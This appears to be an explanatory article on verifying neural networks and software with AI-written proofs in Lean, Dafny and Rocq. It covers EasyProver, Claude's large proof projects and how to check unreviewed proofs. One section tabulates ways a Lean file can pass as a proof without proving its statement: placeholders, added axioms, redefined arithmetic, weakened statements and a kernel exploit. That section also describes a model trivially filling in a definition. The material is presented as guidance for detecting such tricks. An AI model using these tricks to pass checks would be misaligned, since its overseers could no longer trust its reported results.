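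In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools. Not all of these were false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and its developer found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge which tool is right when two disagree. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits. In the worked example with two neurons, y ≤ 2 holds whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But the input (1.00001, 1) gives y = 2.00002, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, counterexamples have had to respect the input limits exactly. If a counterexample misses the output condition by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points,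 but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof.

### Checking a proof with Farkas' lemma

Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but not to check a verifier's answer that no counterexample exists. To support that answer, the verifier can produce a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to the Marabou verifier.

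The certificates use *Farkas' lemma*, a result from the theory of linear programming. It states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them up to reach an obvious contradiction. In symbols, with z as the list of unknowns:

$$Az \le b \text{ has no solution} \iff \text{some } w \ge 0 \text{ satisfies } w^{\mathsf T}A = 0 \text{ and } w^{\mathsf T}b < 0$$

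Take the last case of the worked example, where both neurons are on and y = 2x₁. To violate y ≤ 2.5, an input would have to satisfy these two inequalities:

$$-2x_1 \le -2.5, \qquad x_1 \le 1$$

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so the pair (1, 2) is a complete certificate for this case. Finding the multipliers may require a linear programming solver, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions.

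Marabou stores the problem as equations between variables, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Its certificates need multipliers only for the equations, because the checker can compute the effect of the limits. In this case the equation is y − 2x₁ = 0, with y at least 2.5 and x₁ at most 1. The left-hand side is then at least 0.5, so it can't be 0, and the single multiplier 1 is enough.

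The full certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's search. At each split, the checker confirms that the branches cover both states of the neuron. At the end of each branch, it uses the multipliers to confirm the contradiction. Some steps also need a rule for ReLU because they do not follow from linear equations alone. For instance, if z ≤ 2, then ReLU(z) ≤ 2. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the certificate records such a step by storing the old limit, the new one and the multipliers that prove the step.

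### What certificates cost and what they leave out

Marabou searches more slowly when it produces a certificate because it has to keep extra records. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), it stores two vectors for every variable and updates them as it tightens the variables' bounds.

The main drawback is the size of the proof, since the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five outputs, so it needs at least 305 equations. With one multiplier per equation, a proof with a million final cases could contain 305 million multipliers, or about 2.4 GB at eight bytes each. Checking them would take roughly 13 billion multiplications, since the network has about 13,000 parameters. An ordinary processor can do this in under a minute with floating-point numbers, though exact fractions would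 take longer.

Certificates also do not cover the simplification that Marabou performs before it starts recording, so an error at that stage would go unnoticed. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that certificates work with only some of the tool's features. In the original evaluation, some certificates were wrong even though Marabou's answers were right, probably because of rounding errors. A sound checker rejects a faulty certificate, so the user ends up without a proof instead of accepting a false one.

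The checker may also have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents a checker written in the prover Imandra and a proof of the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on. Because earlier work had suggested that proving the lemma directly would be awkward, the developers proved a version about linear polynomials and wrote a procedure that converts Marabou's certificates to match it.

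Another difficulty is that many verifiers use *abstraction*, which replaces the network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.1x). A verifier could merge the two neurons into 2·ReLU(1.1x), which is never smaller than the original sum. If x is at most 1, the merged version is at most 2.2, so the original is too. A certificate for this argument must prove that the simpler network's output stays within the limit and that the original's output never exceeds the simpler network's. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends Marabou's certificates to this kind of reasoning. A simpler network may need fewer splits, which would make the certificate smaller.

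Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the contest is to have a certificate for every "proved" answer. Certificates would remove most of the need to trust the verifier's code, but users would still have to check that each certificate is about the right network and that the network behaves the same way after rounding.

### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, addresses these remaining gaps by keeping the network and the proof in the same system. The user defines the network once in the proof assistant Lean, in a style similar to PyTorch. TorchLean turns the definition into a *computation graph*, a list of basic operations that shows which results feed into which. It uses this graph to run and train the network, compute bounds and check certificates.

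The same graph can use different kinds of numbers. Real numbers give the function that theorems are usually about, and intervals give bounds. The graph can also use a model of 32-bit arithmetic that defines every bit of the result of each basic operation. Anyone stating a theorem therefore has to specify which arithmetic it covers. Lean also checks the dimensions of every array before the program runs, which catches many of the shape errors that can otherwise remain after a conversion.

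Outside tools such as α,β-CROWN can search for bounds and pass them to TorchLean as certificates. Lean then repeats the bounding steps on its own graph and accepts the result only if the numbers agree. The following table shows what rests on proof and what the user still has to trust:

| Part of the system | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds enclose the true output | Proof in Lean |
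| Training computes the correct derivatives | Proof in Lean for real numbers and supported operations |
| The 32-bit model equals exact arithmetic followed by rounding | Proof in Lean for basic operations, excluding overflow |
| Bounds from α,β-CROWN | A check in Lean for each certificate |
| GPU programs and Lean's built-in fast arithmetic | Tests or assumption |
| Arb/FLINT, an outside library that bounds functions such as exponentials | Assumption |

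The GPU entry matters most for deployment. TorchLean can run a network on a GPU, but there is no Lean proof that the GPU program matches the graph. The order of additions on a GPU may vary, so a hidden switch like the ones Szász and colleagues describe could still work.

Importing a network from another tool still leaves some risk that the verified network differs from the deployed one. For the contest-style tests, a Python script that Lean does not verify converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a format Lean can read. Developers get the full benefit of a single definition only when they build and run the network in TorchLean itself.

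The reported robustness tests are small. The first used a 650-parameter classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits, with no hidden layers. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image. On 30 contest-style problems with larger digit classifiers, TorchLean's own methods proved 6. An outside α-CROWN program found bounds for 13, but these count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked them. TorchLean does not yet include the full branch-and-bound search that the strongest verifiers use.

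The contest-style checks used Lean's fast arithmetic, which the kernel cannot check, so their results also depend on that arithmetic being correct. Using the exact 32-bit model instead can be slow. In one experiment, a step in refining a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

TorchLean can also run larger kinds of model, including GPT-style language models, and George and colleagues have formally defined operations such as attention. To extend the guarantees to a new operation, someone has to define it in Lean, give rules for its derivative and its bounds, and prove those rules correct.

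## Having a language model write the proof

The bounding rules in TorchLean, the argument that ψ prevents an overdose and the invariants of seL4 all needed someone who could write proofs for a proof assistant. Language models can now do much of this writing. They still make mistakes, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that these do little harm in proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The search for Lyapunov functions also relies on a sound verifier to reject invalid candidates.

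### The proving loop

The work starts from a statement that the model may not change. Here is one in Lean, about ReLU on whole numbers:

```
theorem relu_mono (x y : Int) (h : x ≤ y) : max 0 x ≤ max 0 y := by
  sorry
```

The theorem is that a higher input never gives a lower output. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model replaces it with *tactics*, commands that each carry out part of a proof. Suppose it first tries `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities. ReLU is not linear, so the tactic fails, and Lean returns an error with the available facts and the remaining goal. The model reads this and might next try `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic that can split each maximum into two cases. Lean accepts this proof, and the loop ends.

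Harder theorems need intermediate lemmas, and many attempts at each. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Web Services, describe a system for this, EasyProver, in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. The main agent can start sub-agents to try different strategies or prove separate lemmas, and these can start sub-agents of their own. Each sub-agent returns a finished proof, a counterexample or a partial result. The main agent reads the results as they arrive and decides which approaches to continue. The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents.

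Each sub-agent starts with an empty conversation and its own copy of the project. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and failed attempts would soon use up that limit. A sub-agent may need dozens of steps to prove a lemma, but it returns only the lemma. EasyProver also tries several tactics on the same goal in parallel and reports only the one that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the attempts was about 30,000.

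When an agent completes a proof, a separate program rechecks the whole file. It confirms that the statement is unchanged, that no `sorry` remains and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The search ends when the first proof passes. EasyProver also accepts a proof that the statement is false, which is useful because people and models often write false statements about programs.

When many agents work on a very long proof, they need a shared plan. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched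 to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents used the graph to choose what to prove next.

### Explicit proofs and annotated programs

In Lean and Rocq, the finished proof contains every step that the kernel needs, although tactics fill in many of the small ones. In Dafny and Verus, the model writes annotations in the program, and an SMT solver does the rest. The following Dafny program applies ReLU to every entry of an array:

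```
method Relu(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] >= 0
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] >= 0
  {
    if a[i] < 0 { a[i] := 0; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the property that no entry is negative when the program finishes. The model has to find the two `invariant` lines. The second one means that no entry before position i is negative. The solver checks that both invariants hold at the start, when i is 0 and there are no earlier entries, and that each pass through the loop preserves them. At the end, i equals the length of the array, so the second invariant becomes the property. Without that invariant the proof fails, because the invariants are the solver's only information about earlier passes.

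Annotations are much shorter than full proofs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. But choosing annotations requires knowledge of logic that most programmers lack, so Dafny's developers built dafny-annotator, a tool that uses a language model to propose annotations and a search to try them.

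The shorter text has two drawbacks. A solver can run out of time without showing which fact is missing, so a failure helps the model less than Lean's list of remaining goals does. The user also has to trust the solver and the program that turns annotated code into formulas for it to check, both of which are far larger than the kernel of a proof assistant.

### Results on benchmarks

Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver on several collections of theorems. In the table, "resolved" means that EasyProver proved either the statement or its negation. The last column shows the best result from another system in their comparison, and some of those figures count only proofs of the statement itself.

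| Benchmark | Subject | EasyProver resolved | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | University mathematics contest | 669 of 672 | 100% |
| VERINA | Short programs | 189 of 189 | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | Classical algorithms | 77 of 77 | 62.3% |
| NTP4VC | Conditions from industrial verification | 597 of 600 | 3.0% |
| CLEVER | Short programs | 113 of 143 | 54.0% |

NTP4VC is the benchmark closest to ordinary verification work. Its tasks are *verification conditions*, the formulas that a program verifier generates from annotated code. If all the formulas for a program are true, the program meets its specification. EasyProver proved 588 of the tasks and refuted nine. The best earlier system proved 3% with eight attempts at each task. EasyProver had one attempt at each, but an attempt can include hundreds of sub-agents, so the difference partly reflects more computing.

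Ganguly and colleagues did not run the same model with Lean as an ordinary tool, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the system of sub-agents and how much from a better model. The CLEVER result is also hard to interpret, because *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of that benchmark's 161 entries.

### Harder statements about translated programs

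Since most of these benchmarks were nearly used up, Ganguly and colleagues built a pipeline called AEGIS to produce harder ones:

1. A language model writes a solution in the programming language Rust to a puzzle from LeetCode, a website for practising programming.
2. Two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust program into Lean.
3. The pipeline runs both versions on the same test inputs and keeps the program only if all the outputs are correct and match. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 passed.
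4. Another agent reads the puzzle and the Lean program and writes theorems about the program, without proofs. This gave 11,533 statements.
5. The pipeline freezes each statement, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute it.

These statements are harder than the puzzles suggest because they concern the program as a computer runs it. Consider a function that returns the midpoint (a + b)/2 of two unsigned 32-bit numbers, rounded down. In ordinary mathematics it always has an answer, but in the Aeneas translation an addition returns a failure if the sum exceeds 4,294,967,295, the largest number in the format. If a and b are both 3 billion, the addition fails, so the theorem "this function always returns a result" is false. A programmer can avoid the failure by computing a + (b − a)/2 when a ≤ b. The prover then has to show that b − a is never negative and that the final sum never exceeds b.

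One program in the collection sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem covers only two properties, that the program never fails and that the output is as long as the input, so an unsorted output would also satisfy it. The Rust program has 67 lines and six loops. EasyProver needed a file of 336 lines and had to find an invariant for each loop. The first loop copies the input into two lists, and after i positions their lengths are (i + 1)/2 and i/2, rounded down. The last loop reads from both lists in turn, and the proof needs those exact lengths to show that it never reads past the end of either list.

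Finding facts like these was among the hardest parts of the expert's work on seL4. Here a model found them without help, although for a far smaller program.

Ganguly and colleagues tested EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 statements, allowing 30 minutes for each. They left out statements that the second agent had written to be false and any that a quick random test had refuted. EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7%. The rate was 66.7% for puzzles that LeetCode rates as easy and 37.6% for hard ones. It also varied by kind of statement, from 84.1% for edge cases to 31.0% for explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. One theorem that EasyProver failed to prove stated only that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error.

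EasyProver left 943 statements unresolved and refuted none. A model wrote the statements, so some of those 943 may be false. EasyProver therefore proved at least 52.7% of the true statements, and it might prove more with a longer time limit. The accepted files have a median length of 104 lines, and the longest has 1,167.

### Proofs about compiled programs

A larger project, from October 2026, starts from existing tests. *Fuzzing* tests software by running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source libraries. For each library, programmers write one or more *harnesses*, small programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library. For instance, a harness for an XML reader passes the bytes to the reader and exits.

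Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude turn such tests into proofs. Claude proved that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). It proved this for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The proofs are written in Rocq and total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

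Using existing tests avoids much of the work of writing specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026), a study of specifications for AI-written proofs, explains that the test harness defines correct behaviour. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that compression loses no data.

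But a harness can also specify too little of what a library should do. A decoder that turned every picture black would pass a harness that only checks for crashes, and a proof about the decoder would not cover the encoder in the same library. *Pre-QED* raises a similar doubt, that harnesses written for fuzzing may not suit verification.

The proofs concern compiled machine code, so an error in compiling the programs cannot invalidate them, but they rest on other assumptions. The harness and the theorem have to express what people mean by correct behaviour. The mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux have to match the real ones. The Rocq checker has to be sound, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it relies on. The programs also have to be single-threaded and *statically linked*, meaning each program file contains all the library code it uses.

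The work exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) mentions that they had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds and adds that Claude also prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, that made the library write outside its allotted memory on certain inputs.

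*Pre-QED* notes that the proofs need essentially no manual review, so the main task left for people is to check the assumptions and the statement. The paper puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. According to OpenNET, a typical program has about 18,000 processor instructions, which works out to about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Using fewer tokens is the first improvement that *Pre-QED* lists. If Claude wrote all 180 million lines at ten tokens per line, the finished text would take 1.8 billion tokens, not counting failed attempts. Reusing proofs would help, because many programs contain copies of the same library functions.

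The same project includes an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of the language. To test whether the interpreter behaves like CPython, the standard implementation, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases. Such testing is needed even with a proof, because the formal description may not match CPython.

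AI agents have also worked on verifying a whole operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof about xv6, a small system that MIT wrote for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 per line of code. The original seL4 proof (2009) had about 27. The ratios are not directly comparable, because the xv6 proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, while the seL4 proof stopped at the C code. Proof length is also no longer a good measure of human effort, because AI agents can write proofs.

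The agents' work revealed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the mathematical description of the RISC-V processor, and one in a tool that exports such descriptions to Lean. Bugs like the last two could mean that a finished proof does not hold for the real machine, so being able to expose them is a useful feature of proof attempts. The theorem covers *safety* properties, such as never crashing. It does not guarantee that programs keep making progress, so a kernel that froze forever could satisfy it. It also does not show that one program cannot read another's data.

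### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, usually with glibc, the standard C library on Linux. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover RISC-V programs built with a simpler library called musl. They therefore do not apply to the machine code someone gets by compiling the same source code for a laptop.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 wrote a Lean description of x86 programs under Linux. They then proved a security property for all runs of one program that uses glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

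Even a simple program is complicated at this level. Before its own code begins, a glibc program on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a musl program on RISC-V. The start-up code includes a function that compares two pieces of text. In musl, this function has 14 instructions and four jumps. The glibc version used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

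The theorem holds under narrower conditions than its description might suggest. It assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It guarantees a specified ending only for runs that get past start-up, during which the program may still crash or get stuck. The project began in mid-September 2026, and Leip published the result on 30 October, so the description of x86 and the first proofs took about six weeks. One proved program is far from 239, but later proofs can use the description of the processor and many of the lemmas.

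### How much expert time this saves

*Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, gives the most direct estimate of how much time AI agents save experts who work with a proof assistant. The agents wrote verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while working out its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Three experts finished these projects in two weeks. They estimate that the proofs would have taken about half a year by hand.

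The experts spent six person-weeks. How much effort the agents saved depends on whether the estimate of half a year means the work of one person or of all three. Six person-weeks is less than a quarter of what one person would work in half a year (about 26 weeks), and one thirteenth of what three people would. Both comparisons rely on an estimate because nobody repeated the work without the agents, and Ioannidis and colleagues call their own evidence anecdotal.

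The experts still described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. This is a smaller role than in the 2025 account from Galois, in which the model completed many difficult proof steps alone but needed an expert to act as its project manager. EasyProver needs no human help between the statement and the proof, at least for statements it can settle in half an hour.

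How long this work takes still depends on expertise. Reviewing a specification means noticing what it fails to require, such as a sorted output in the example above. A beginner may see only that Lean has accepted the proof and miss an omission that an expert may spot in a minute. Experts also guided Zellic's project, and they had to decide how to describe the processor and which assumptions were acceptable.

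### AI-written proofs about AI software

Most of these proofs concern ordinary software, though AI systems contain a good deal of that. The clearest case so far is the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts asking it to describe the toolkit's code formally in Lean. This resulted in 16 sets of corrections. Some fixed *race conditions*, faults that appear only when two operations finish in a particular order. Ordinary tests often miss these because the order rarely occurs.

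Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but note that such a run does not show the code is correct. The proofs are about the Lean description, which the model wrote itself. If the description omits a step that the real code performs, the proof may not hold for the toolkit. AEGIS reduces this risk by translating the code mechanically and comparing outputs.

Another way is to prove that the code matches the description. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company Category, describes how engineers there verified a rule that keeps accounts able to pay their fees. They began before any code existed, and within a few weeks they found a design flaw through the proof work. Later they proved that the C++ function for the rule is equivalent to their description of it.

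Other parts of an AI system also have requirements that people can state exactly. A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and joining the tokens again should give back the original text:

$$\mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{encode}(t)) = t \quad \text{for every text } t$$

A GPU program that multiplies matrices should return the correct product to within a stated rounding error. This requirement has the same form as the requirement that decompression reverses compression, which some of the fuzzing harnesses already check. A proof that the program meets it would replace one of the assumptions TorchLean has to make. However, GPU programs do many additions at once, and the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover only single-threaded code.

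### Correct code can run any network

Suppose someone proved that all the software that runs a network is correct. Leaving rounding aside, the theorem would be

$$\forall W\; \forall x:\; \mathrm{run}(W, x) = f_W(x)$$

Here W stands for the weights, f_W for the function they define, and run for the program. The theorem holds for every W, including the weights of a badly trained network.

Bollig's two tiny networks have the same shape, so the same program can run both. One returns the larger of its two inputs, and the other returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. The theorem about the program can't imply that the output is always the larger input, because that is false for the second network. The Dafny program has the same limitation, since it sets negative numbers to zero correctly whether they come from a good classifier or a useless one. Any proof about what a network has learned must therefore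 use the values of its weights.

A proof about the program is still useful when combined with a network verifier. If the verifier proves that f_W never exceeds 2.4, and a second proof shows that the program's rounding error is at most 0.001, then the program's output never exceeds 2.401.

Language models can help with proofs about a network's behaviour when the argument has a structure that one can write down. The proof that ψ prevents an overdose is about as long as EasyProver's longest, though its calculus may make it harder than other proofs of that length. A proof that an ordinary image classifier is robust may instead consist of bounds for a million separate cases, with no known shorter reason why they all hold. A network verifier can compute those bounds much faster than a language model can write them out. For such proofs, a language model is more useful for writing the verifier, as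 Claude Code did for Vibecheck, or for proving that the verifier's rules are sound.

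## Checking a proof that no person has read

Reading Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one line per second would take 150 days without a break. Older formal proofs had human authors who knew what was in them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. If nobody has read a proof, confidence in it has to come from its statement and from the software that accepted it.

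The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a procedure for this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It consists of four questions about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-written one:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three. The first requires someone who understands both versions of the statement.

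### Does the formal statement match?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\; n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The original theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it checks only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true.

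A mistake that makes the theorem statement false does limited harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants a proof that an image classifier is robust to changes of up to ε = 1/255, and the model writing the statement in Lean declares ε as a natural number. Lean then rounds 1/255 down to 0, so the theorem covers only the unaltered image, and a single run of the network is enough to prove it.

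A Lean expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Human experts check Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, but it does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

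He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because if one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to fit every group would make the theorem trivially true, so someone still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One such paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves only Corollary 5.4.

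Even when the formal and written theorem statements match, their proofs may differ. OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up is an example. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that its Lean proof does not follow the written one. A Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that each step of the written proof is right. Anyone who wants to reuse a step has to check it separately.

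### Does the code compile?

Compiling a proof can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

Compiling can also be dangerous, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build. Such a program could delete files or tamper with later checks, so Buzzard used a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can change.

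The result of a check can also depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 AI-written Lean files behind the site's own pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release. Nobody had edited the other files, but eight theorems in them now depended on an additional standard axiom because the new release supplied a different proof of a basic fact. Anyone who publishes a proof should therefore record which version of Lean it needs.

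### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile without containing a valid proof of what it appears to prove. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, demonstrates six ways to do this with tiny Lean files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The table lists them with one further trick, a weakened statement:

| Trick | How it works | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
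| Placeholder | `sorry` takes the place of the proof | Build warning; axiom listing |
| Added axiom | The file declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Axiom listing |
| Skipped check | A debugging option stores a theorem that the kernel never checked | Running the stored proof through a kernel |
| Changed operation | The plus sign adds an extra 1 | Frozen statement, or a reader |
| Changed numbers | The only number in the system is 0, so 2 + 2 and 5 are both 0 | Frozen statement, or a reader |
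| Faulty definition | "Prime" lacks the condition that the number is at least 2, so 1 is prime | A reader |
| Weakened statement | The file proves Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4 | Frozen statement, or a reader |

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones. A placeholder anywhere in the chain appears as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

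Another axiom to look for is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which appears when a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation that would be slow in the kernel. Compiled code is useful for proofs about neural networks, which may need millions of multiplications, but the result then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that external checkers cannot check such proofs.

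The changed plus sign and the changed numbers passed every automatic check that Sonny ran, including one with a second kernel. The proofs are valid, but they are about something other than ordinary arithmetic. Catching such changes automatically requires comparing the proved statement with a *frozen statement*, a copy that the model cannot edit. EasyProver's final check includes this comparison.

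Lean Comparator is a public tool for the same purpose. The user writes a challenge file with the theorem and a placeholder for its proof, and the model supplies a solution file. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a simple format. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files. A solution that redefines the plus sign fails this check. The tool also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts the proof.

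The challenge file itself has to be right. If it contains the faulty definition of a prime number, Comparator will confirm a proof that 1 is prime.

A challenge can also leave too much open. Suppose the user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for a statement A and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when A does. The user expects A to be "true" or "false". A model can instead define A as the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver fills in a definition.

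### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

All these automatic checks rely on the kernel, so a kernel bug can make them all fail at once. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The file had no placeholders and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

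Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug involved *nested inductive types*, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle a tree that occurs inside a list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees. If a container type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression given for that parameter could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows.

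Lean's normal input stage catches the invalid expression. The exploit bypassed that stage by using a program inside the Lean file to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict such programs. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject invalid definitions on its own.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the notes for the corrected release, states that the exploit worked even through Comparator.

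The current version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, would have caught Kumar's proof. The proof had also passed nanoda, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar's proof was built to exploit both that bug and Lean's. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its code for these types was translated from the official kernel's. Agreement between kernels is weaker evidence if they share code, as with the two network verifiers that shared a faulty library.

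The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker found an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He sees the amount of logic in Lean's kernel as the problem. Isabelle instead derives features such as recursive data types from a few basic rules, so a mistake in deriving them cannot produce a false theorem.

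De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one he found. Because this was a deliberate search, it shows what a second kernel can catch, but not that one has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use. Nanoda also doesn't catch everything, since it shared another kernel bug described in the Lean Language Reference. Lean4lean probably did not have that bug.

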